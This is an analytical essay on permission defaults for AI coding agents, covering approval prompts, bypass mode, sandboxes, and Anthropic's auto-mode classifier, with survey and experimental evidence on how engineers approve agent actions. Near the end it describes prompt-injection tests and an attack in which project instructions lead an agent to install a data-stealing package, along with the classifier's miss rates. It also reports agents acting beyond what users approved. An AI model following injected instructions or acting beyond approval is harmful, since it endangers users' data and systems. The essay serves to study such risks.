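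Even so, they report that frustration with these restrictions led users to turn off the sandbox or write very broad rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with protections switched off.

People at a company that builds coding agents probably know more about the risks than most engineers do, but a minority of them still removed most of the protection. Knowing the risks did not make the approval prompts less annoying. However, Trębacz and colleagues were presenting an alternative to manual approval, and they do not say how large this minority was.

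#### The default effect may still have been large

A default can have a strong effect even when most users change it. Suppose 38% of users kept manual approval, the highest share consistent with Anthropic's figures if the first two describe the same population. If only 5% would have chosen manual approval under a different default, the default effect was 33 percentage points, but if 35% would have chosen it, the effect was only 3 points.

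So the June figures can't show whether engineers are more or less susceptible to defaults than other people. They do show that most users turned off at least some of the prompts when the default interrupted their work all day. Many used bypass mode, which removes the prompts, even though the default could be read as clear advice against it and Anthropic had put the word "dangerously" in the option's name.

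### Could engineers be making an informed choice?

Engineers may switch away from manual approval because they have weighed the risks and decided that the prompts aren't worth the time. They can see this default, and nobody ends up in bypass mode by accident. The software developer Simon Willison, who worries a lot about attacks on coding agents, thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. If he is right, a well-informed engineer has good reason to want something other than manual approval.

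Some evidence suggests that engineers consider risk when they grant permissions to coding agents. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 81.3% when the agent's access was clearly limited. More than half said they would never let an agent act as the computer's administrator, and 22.4% refused to give any blanket permission.

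If people behave as these answers suggest, some of the sessions that began in bypass mode ran in containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. Anthropic does not say how many, but if most did, the 25% figure would be much less worrying.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from writing documentation to security. If developers adjusted that independence to the risk, it should vary a lot with the kind of work. But the kind of work accounted for only 2.1% of the variation, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6%.

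The remaining 70% could include sensible individual adjustments, such as one developer being strict about databases and another about security. It could also be measurement error. But developers who gave their agents more independence did not compensate with more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a type of work with a safeguard, and found no significant relationship between independence and safeguard use in any of them.

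In the same survey, only 27% of developers said they usually used their tool's default AI model, which suggests that developers don't keep every default that takes no effort to keep. They can soon see whether another model writes better code or costs less, but they may use bypass mode for months without seeing the harm it can cause. Turning off prompts nearly always saves time, so engineers may abandon this protective default much as the participants in Roth and colleagues' experiment abandoned theirs.

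Broad allow rules are harder to explain as a considered choice. Someone who has thought carefully about an agent's access might use bypass mode in a container, or write narrow rules for a few routine commands. A rule that allows any Python program on an ordinary computer removes most of the protection while appearing to keep it. Some engineers surely understand and accept this, but others might write the rule to get rid of an annoying prompt without thinking about what else it allows.

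Saving effort can be part of an informed choice, so the two explanations overlap. Saving effort better fits the evidence as the main reason engineers leave the default, though concern about risk seems to affect when and how far some of them do. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning engineers to work in a container or on a computer with valuable files, with the same tasks and number of prompts in both. Many more engineers should turn off the prompts in the container if they weigh the risks, but the difference should be small if they mainly want to save effort.

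## Do engineers read what agents ask them to approve?

Engineers often don't closely read what agents ask them to approve. Most developers in one survey said they frequently approve some kinds of agent action without close review, and in one experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command hidden among a coding agent's ordinary requests. Nobody has shown whether experienced engineers do better, because none of these studies compares approval decisions by years of programming.

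### Approving is a habit, not a default

An engineer who uses manual approval settles on that setting once but still has to decide at every permission prompt. If the engineer ignores a prompt, the agent waits and the action doesn't happen, so the default is not to approve. Claude Code users override that default and approve 97% of the time, according to Anthropic.

A high approval rate is therefore not a default effect, though it may have similar causes. Approving takes one keypress and lets the work continue, while rejecting often means explaining what the agent should do instead. Engineers may also take the request as advice, since the agent presumably proposed the command because it would help. After a hundred harmless requests, they may approve the next one without thinking, much as some of de Haan and Linde's participants kept accepting a preselected option after it had stopped being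 a good one.

This distinction matters because a distracted engineer at the keyboard can still approve something dangerous, unlike one who is away.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

The approval rate alone doesn't tell us whether anyone read the prompts. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad:

| | Requests approved | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, who rejects only the bad requests | 97% | 30 of 30 |
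| Careless reviewer, who rejects 30 requests at random | 97% | About 1 of 30 |

Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If fewer than 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%.

Users reject plans much more often than permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. But the gap would probably be large even if they read plans and prompts equally carefully. A request to run the project's tests leaves little to disagree with, while a plan for rebuilding a login page may contain a dozen choices that an engineer wants to change. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a revision.

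The approval rate may also have risen, since Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, users now reject 3% of prompts, down from 7%. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also make fewer bad requests, and allow rules change which requests produce a prompt.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Testing whether people read the prompts requires knowing which requests are bad and counting how many of them people approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

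Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the low figure. The commands were recognisable, since the software that checks actions in auto mode blocked 89% of them.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or tiredness may explain the drop, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw fewer, for example by working faster or reading less from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared.

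Tiredness can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. If all testers had stayed that alert, the overall share who didn't approve it would have been 17% instead of 13.6%.

#### Would they have been more careful with their own projects?

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Approving a command that wipes a disk isn't reckless if the disk belongs to a test machine. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they are less attentive in a controlled environment, and the testers may have been too.

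They also knew less about the project than its owner would. An engineer is more likely to notice a threat to a database that her customers use every day than to one she first saw twenty minutes ago.

Other features of the study could have made the testers more careful than engineers normally are. People usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Every session also contained a dangerous request, while an engineer at work might not see one for weeks. People who keep seeing harmless results tend to neglect rare harms.

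The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Engineers working on their own projects would probably catch more, but they would have to catch far more for manual approval to look reliable. If they caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

It is also unclear how many of the testers were software engineers. The article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". The published results don't divide them by skill or experience, so the study can't show whether expertise helped.

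### When reading the prompt is not enough

Some prompts don't contain the information an engineer would need to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 they had faced prompts that showed a command but not its effect on their files. (A few reports fell into both groups.)

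One of these prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine because many projects have a setup script with that name, but the prompt doesn't show what the script does. An expert who reads only the prompt knows no more about this script than a beginner does. Unlike the beginner, the expert knows that the file is worth opening, but opening it takes longer than approving the request.

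The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how common uninformative prompts are. They do suggest that a person can read every word of a prompt and still approve something harmful. One engineer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they had approved a request expecting the agent to do one thing, but it did another.

### What engineers say about their own reading

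Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| Way of handling requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

("Approve by default" describes a habit here, since the agent still waits if nobody answers.)

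Many engineers read selectively. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, because mistakenly letting an agent read a file usually does less damage than mistakenly letting it delete one.

Reading some requests more carefully than others only works if people notice which ones deserve it. Most of the testers approved a dangerous command that should have stood out. The survey respondents may overestimate how careful they are, just as some of the surgeons at Michigan underestimated the influence of their software's default. The two studies involved different people in different situations, so the contrast between them doesn't prove this.

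The interviews suggest that whether engineers read permission requests depends as much on the number of requests as on what the engineers intend. One engineer who reads each request before deciding called the process exhausting. Another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." A third often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

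### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers to test whether those who review an agent's code carefully also read its permission requests carefully. They asked how often the developers gave approval without close review for each of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files.

Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of risky action without close review. They were more careful with some types than others. The share who often approved a given type without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

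Careful code review made little difference:

| | Developers | Often approved some type of action without close review |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 105 | 61% |
| Other developers | 97 | 67% |

The 6-percentage-point difference is not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from −7 to 19 points, so careful code reviewers could be somewhat more careful when approving actions. The result suggests that many careful code reviewers approve actions carelessly, but it is weaker evidence that care in reviewing code is unrelated to care in approving actions.

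Reviewing code and approving an action are different tasks. An engineer can read code at her own pace and come back to it tomorrow. A permission prompt interrupts her other work, and she has to predict what a command will do. The command's effects may never appear in the code. If an agent reads a password file, for example, the finished program can look exactly the same.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Or people who like to check details may do so everywhere.

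#### Knowing about incidents

Developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents were less careful by this measure. Among those aware of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and for how long people had used agents. They needed this control because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause injury or other serious harm, also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully.

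This doesn't show that reading about an incident makes people careless, because the survey measured everything at once. Some developers may know about an incident because they approved the action that caused it. Others may be more aware of their own bad habits and more willing to admit them. The group that knew of no problems was also small, at 46 people. One engineer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues reported becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

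Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people read the prompts. This is consistent with the behaviour of OpenAI's own staff, some of whom wrote very broad rules for its coding agent.

#### The least supervised agents

Agents' independence depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work, so Wu and colleagues checked whether developers who give their agents more independence compensate by reading requests more closely. In 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action they tested, these developers tended to approve requests less carefully.

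This makes manual approval a weaker safeguard than it appears. In the survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, making it the most common safeguard. The people whose agents act most freely may pay the least attention to these requests.

Even so, these reports describe habits and don't measure how often engineers make mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or harmless. They also didn't ask respondents about allow rules. A developer whose rules already let routine commands through would need to read the remaining prompts more closely than one who sees every request.

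### Does attention fade with practice?

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked reviewers' recorded decisions on pull requests over seven months of 2025, rather than relying on memory, which is a poor way to measure gradual change. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. Unlike a permission prompt, it comes after the agent has done the work, but it gives the reviewer a similar chance to stop a mistake.

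The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. It compared their earliest reviews with their latest:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

(In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving the change or asking for corrections.)

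When the researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, 52% of people had become more likely to approve, 28% had become less likely, and 20% hadn't changed.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had instead learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before, and so leave as many comments. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however closely she reads.

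The agents received updates during those months, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Approval of pull requests from humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. That pattern fits either a growing habit of approving agents' work or a real improvement in that work.

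The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of this was probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long people spent reading.

Both explanations may be partly right. In the laboratory experiments on practice, people checked less when the preselected answer was usually correct, and reviewers have the same experience as agents improve. The danger is that reviewers would also check less if the agents improved at routine work while their rare mistakes remained just as serious.

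### Years of programming

None of these studies reports whether more experienced programmers read permission requests more carefully. Wu and colleagues asked about programming experience but don't break down approval habits by experience. Salerno and colleagues asked about years in IT, but they asked few background questions overall and say they can't compare respondents by seniority. Anthropic's study of expertise didn't cover approval decisions.

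The 18 interviews provide only anecdotal evidence. The engineer who found it exhausting to review every request was mid-level, while a senior engineer sometimes bypassed the prompts and described "just cross[ing] my fingers". Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the second case shows that senior engineers aren't always careful.

#### People without software backgrounds

A study of novices gives a useful contrast, though not a fair comparison. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

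In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and stopped 60% of the others, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. This looks far better than the testers' 13.6%, but the tasks were very different:

| | Paid testers | People without software backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
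| Bad requests stopped | 13.6% | 60% |

People who see a questionable request every few minutes have good reason to keep reading. These participants also saw only 18 prompts and could understand them without technical knowledge. The number and wording of prompts may therefore matter more than who reads them, so the comparison doesn't show that novices are more careful than developers.

Some of the actions that went beyond the task were fairly harmless. Most people (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the share of these actions that people stopped to about 68%.

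Another group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant made a request. When it then asked to do something beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

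Even if the requests removed by "never" rules count as refusals, the approval rate is still about 58%, so those rules alone don't explain why it was higher. Yan can't say why it was. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk by setting rules, although the study didn't test this. Some members of this group joined later without random assignment, but the result was similar when Yan used only the original random sample.

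Before the simulated day, participants had also said how the assistant should handle a set of example actions. The group with rules later received 56 prompts for actions beyond the task that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

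## What should happen when the permissive setting becomes the default?

Most software engineers will probably keep the permissive setting, because switching away from it would give them more work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Its announcement, updated in October, doesn't give the number who have kept it, so predictions about the change could still be proved wrong. A high number wouldn't by itself show why users kept the setting, since people keep defaults out of inertia and also because they think the default is the better option.

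### Who got the new default

In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier checks the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to everyone on 10 July, but at first users had to turn it on themselves. From 14 August, what happened to a new session depended on the user's plan and earlier choices:

| User | New sessions from 14 August |
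|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team plan, no default set | Started in auto mode |
| Same plans, had set a default | Kept that default, though some users saw a one-time prompt offering auto mode |
| Team plan, administrator had set a default | No change |
| Enterprise plan, or access through the API or a cloud provider | Auto mode remained opt-in |

People who saw the one-time prompt kept their old default unless they accepted the offer, according to a weekly digest from Anthropic (2026).

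The exemption in the last row was short-lived. timwei (2026) reports in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* that an update on 25 September made auto mode the default on every plan. Anthropic's December documentation also describes recent versions as starting in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. Administrators can still set another default or turn auto mode off.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

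Some engineers will find the new default, auto mode, stricter than their previous setup. It is more permissive than manual approval, but it adds checks for anyone who used bypass mode. It also ignores allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as `python *`, until the user switches to another mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

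### What rival products do by default

In May 2026, OpenAI's Codex worked inside its sandbox by default and asked the user before going beyond it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's configuration guide also described a setting that sent these requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this setting changes who reviews a request but does not change the sandbox.

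GitHub Copilot has a cautious default for approving proposed changes to a project. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot can approve changes only if an administrator turns this on for the enterprise, organisation or repository.

| | What the AI may do by default | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions | A second AI model |
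| Codex, May 2026 | Work inside a sandbox without network access | The user |
| Copilot code review | Comment on a pull request | Administrators, who can let it approve |

Codex's default should take less effort to use than Claude Code's old one, because the agent asks for approval much less often. If effort is the main reason people switch away from manual approval, a larger share of Codex users should have kept their default. Comparable usage figures from the two companies would test this.

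### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to be right.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Most engineers who had never set a default will still use auto mode after six months | 90% | Fewer than half start most of their sessions in auto mode |
| People who had already chosen a setting will move to auto mode less | 95% | They move as much as the others, or more |
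| Users will examine the detailed rules less than the mode itself | 85% | Users can say what the classifier blocks as accurately as they can name their mode |
| Experience without accidents will not bring people back to manual approval | 80% | The same people use manual approval more as accident-free sessions add up |
| Administrators' defaults will govern many skilled users | 85% | Where administrators set a default, engineers' modes vary as much as they do elsewhere |

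#### Keeping a default that saves work

Unlike manual approval, auto mode is easier to keep using than to switch away from. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Endorsement also favours the new default, because Anthropic used to describe manual approval as the safe choice and now recommends auto mode to most users.

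This prediction is most likely to fail if the classifier annoys people and they switch to bypass mode. That doesn't seem to be common so far. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. An engineer who is blocked that rarely has little to gain by switching.

#### People who had already chosen

This prediction is almost certain to come true because of how Anthropic made the change. Users who had already set a default keep it unless they change it, so auto mode is still opt-in for them.

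Firmer preferences should widen the gap. German workers with more years in mini-jobs switched away from both pension defaults more often than newcomers did. Engineers who have looked up the approval settings probably care more about them than engineers who haven't.

To separate preferences from the product's rules, Anthropic would need a case where the new default applies to both groups. New computers might provide one, because Claude Code stores a user's default in a settings file, and an engineer who sets up a laptop without copying that file probably starts in auto mode. If most engineers who had chosen a setting restore it within a few days, they still want it. If they stay in auto mode, their old setting had lasted mainly because nothing had reset it.

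#### Rules that users seldom see

Users can see the mode at the bottom of the screen and change it with Shift+Tab. It is much harder for them to see the rules behind it, which cover what the classifier blocks, which folders have special protection and which allow rules it ignores. As with Java's encryption mode, users who don't know about these defaults can't object to them.

timwei used auto mode every day, and noticed only after it stopped Claude from searching for stored passwords that they couldn't say what it was blocking. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a less welcome surprise. A July release added a 60-second timer, after which the agent could carry on without the user's answer to its question. Alders did notice, and wrote about 6,000 words on it, but most users are unlikely to investigate a release so thoroughly.

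Some engineers do adjust the rules. Vorwerck describes a platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, use their settings to block the most dangerous commands. But both companies appear in an article about successful customers, and deny rules were rare in the settings files UpGuard collected.

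#### Experience without accidents

If harm is rare, users will find in most sessions that auto mode saves time and does no damage. Participants in Roth and colleagues' study abandoned a protective default after similar feedback, and here users would have to switch back to a protective setting. Even before the change, Claude Code users who had run more sessions relied more on automatic approval.

Auto mode may also seem safer to users than it is. They see when the classifier blocks an action, but they may find out much later, or never, that it let a harmful one through.

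An accident, or news of someone else's, could well send people back to manual approval for a while, so 80% seems high enough. Switching to manual temporarily for risky work wouldn't refute the prediction. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. He does this whether or not his recent sessions went well.

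#### Administrators' defaults

Many engineers don't choose their own starting mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the company's own configuration, which turns on the reviewer agent and requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox. Employees can't opt out of the sandbox requirement, so it is a rule rather than a default.

Physicians moved the number of tablets they prescribed only part of the way towards a hospital's default. Engineers have only a few modes to choose from, so they are more likely to either keep the mode an administrator sets or switch to a different one.

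Administrators face defaults too. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a new version of Claude's projects feature starts turning on for eligible Team organisations from 9 December unless an owner selects "Keep disabled". An administrator who ignored the September update to Claude Code gave auto mode to every engineer who had no default of their own. One administrator's inaction can therefore decide the starting mode for hundreds of people who know more about coding agents than the administrator does.

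### If 30% choose auto mode and 85% keep it

In a hypothetical example, 30% of users choose auto mode when manual approval is the default, and 85% have it when auto mode is the default. The default effect is 85 − 30 = 55 percentage points.

If nobody rejects a setting because it is the default, 100 users divide into 30 who have auto mode on under either default, 15 who have it off under either, and 55 who keep whichever setting is the default.

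Those 55 people need not be careless. Some may have wanted auto mode all along and never got round to changing the setting. A third group, who have to pick a mode before their first session, would show how common this is:

| | Manual is the default | Must choose | Auto is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people want auto mode | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| Most people don't want it | 30% | 35% | 85% |

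In the first row, 50 of the 55 points come from the old default, which kept people on a setting they would not have picked. The new default mostly gives them the one they would have. In the second row, 50 points come from the new default, which gives half of all users a setting they would have turned down if asked. The keeping rate is 85% in both rows.

### Why before and after may mislead

If Anthropic compared the share of users in auto mode in early August with the share in October, the difference would reflect both the new default and anything else that changed in between.

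On 7 August, a week before it changed the default, Anthropic stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's extra work. The product was also changing, and auto mode had been available to everyone for only five weeks, so its use might have grown anyway. If the share choosing it would have reached 50% by October without the new default, the default's true effect in the example is 35 points, not 55.

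A change in who uses Claude Code could push the estimate the other way. Anthropic found in February that newer users were less likely to give Claude full freedom. Suppose 50% of experienced users and 10% of new users choose auto mode under opt-in. With equal numbers of each, the average is 30%. If new users grow to three-quarters of the total, the opt-in average falls to 20%, and the default effect in October is 65 points.

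Other problems are smaller but would still show up in the logs:

- A bug started some newly installed copies in manual approval even though auto mode was the user's default, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*.
- Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks could make it look as if users had switched back.
- In the other Claude apps, the new default arrived soon after a redesign. Anthropic combined ordinary chat with Cowork for individual subscribers in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced the same for large organisations in October.

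Comparing the other plans with Enterprise partly solves this problem, because auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise customers for about six weeks longer. If its use rose from 30% to 85% on the other plans and from 30% to 45% among Enterprise customers over that period, the estimated effect of the default would be 55 − 15 = 40 percentage points. But the price cut didn't apply to Enterprise customers, and their administrators could already make auto mode the default, so the default wasn't the only difference between the groups.

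### A randomised rollout

An experiment could avoid most of these problems and also test whether experts follow the default less. It might work like this:

1. Recruit people who are about to use Claude Code for the first time and have no saved settings or administrator's default.
2. Before they start, test what they know about agent permissions. One question could ask what a rule for `python *` allows. Record their programming experience and their use of other coding agents separately.
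3. Within each level of knowledge, randomly assign people to start in manual approval, start in auto mode, or choose a mode themselves. Give everyone the same version at the same price.
4. After three months, record which mode each person uses. Report how many people in each group have stopped using the product, and count them in the total.
5. Compare the default effect among novices with the effect among experts.

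The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Auto mode when manual is the default | Auto mode when auto is the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 25% | 85% | 60 points |
| Experts | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

The experiment would need about 500 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference. That makes about 2,000 people, plus those who have to choose. This should be feasible for Anthropic, whose June study of expertise used sessions from about 235,000 people.

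Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. In this example, the effect is larger among novices in percentage points (60 versus 50), but slightly larger among experts as a share of the possible change (50 of 60 points, or 83%, versus 60 of 75, or 80%).

### Inertia or a better option?

If Anthropic eventually reports that nearly everyone kept auto mode, it could mean that engineers accept whatever they are given, or that they had good reasons to accept it. Both could be true, since a person can be too busy to look at a setting and still be better off with it.

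Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people actually practise it. In its study of paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that people had approved, while people stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

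The second comparison is weaker than it looks. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so there may have been more to damage in those sessions. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and the two modes may not produce flags at the same rate. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 300 manual sessions and 1 in 100 auto sessions, 30,000 sessions of each kind would include about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto sessions.

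#### Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

The case also includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with its reviewer agent.

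But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, without the classifier. The models themselves must have resisted nearly all of them, which left almost no room for the classifier to improve the result. There was more room for improvement in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer agent. Adding the reviewer agent was associated with a reduction of about 70% in that rate.

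Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found in a separate test that the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks. That fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Willison prefers auto mode to manual approval, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He also wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. In one attack he describes, a project's instructions tell the agent to download files with a package that secretly steals data before it runs the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

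In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) raises a different concern, that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. He had chosen auto mode in June, knew what it did and accepted responsibility for the results. He would still configure it himself.

#### Do people leave when they should?

In Altmann and colleagues' model, it makes sense to follow a default set by someone who knows more than you and wants what you want. Anthropic has seen far more sessions and attacks than any single engineer has. But it also benefits when people use its agent for more work, and it advertises that teams with auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Engineers therefore have reason to trust the default somewhat less than if Anthropic gained nothing from it.

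Anthropic's staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. They should know the product well, but auto mode is the default there too, so their use of it is inconclusive.

A more informative test would be whether people leave auto mode when it suits them badly. Anthropic still advises users to review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. If engineers accept auto mode for good reasons, those working on production systems should switch to manual approval much more often than those building prototypes, but if inertia keeps them there, the two groups should switch at similar rates. Kunsman's habits fit the first pattern, as do those of an engineer at Nuro who uses auto mode for all of his coding but checks each action when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Both examples come from an article that Anthropic published to promote auto mode,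 so usage records from ordinary customers would be much better evidence.
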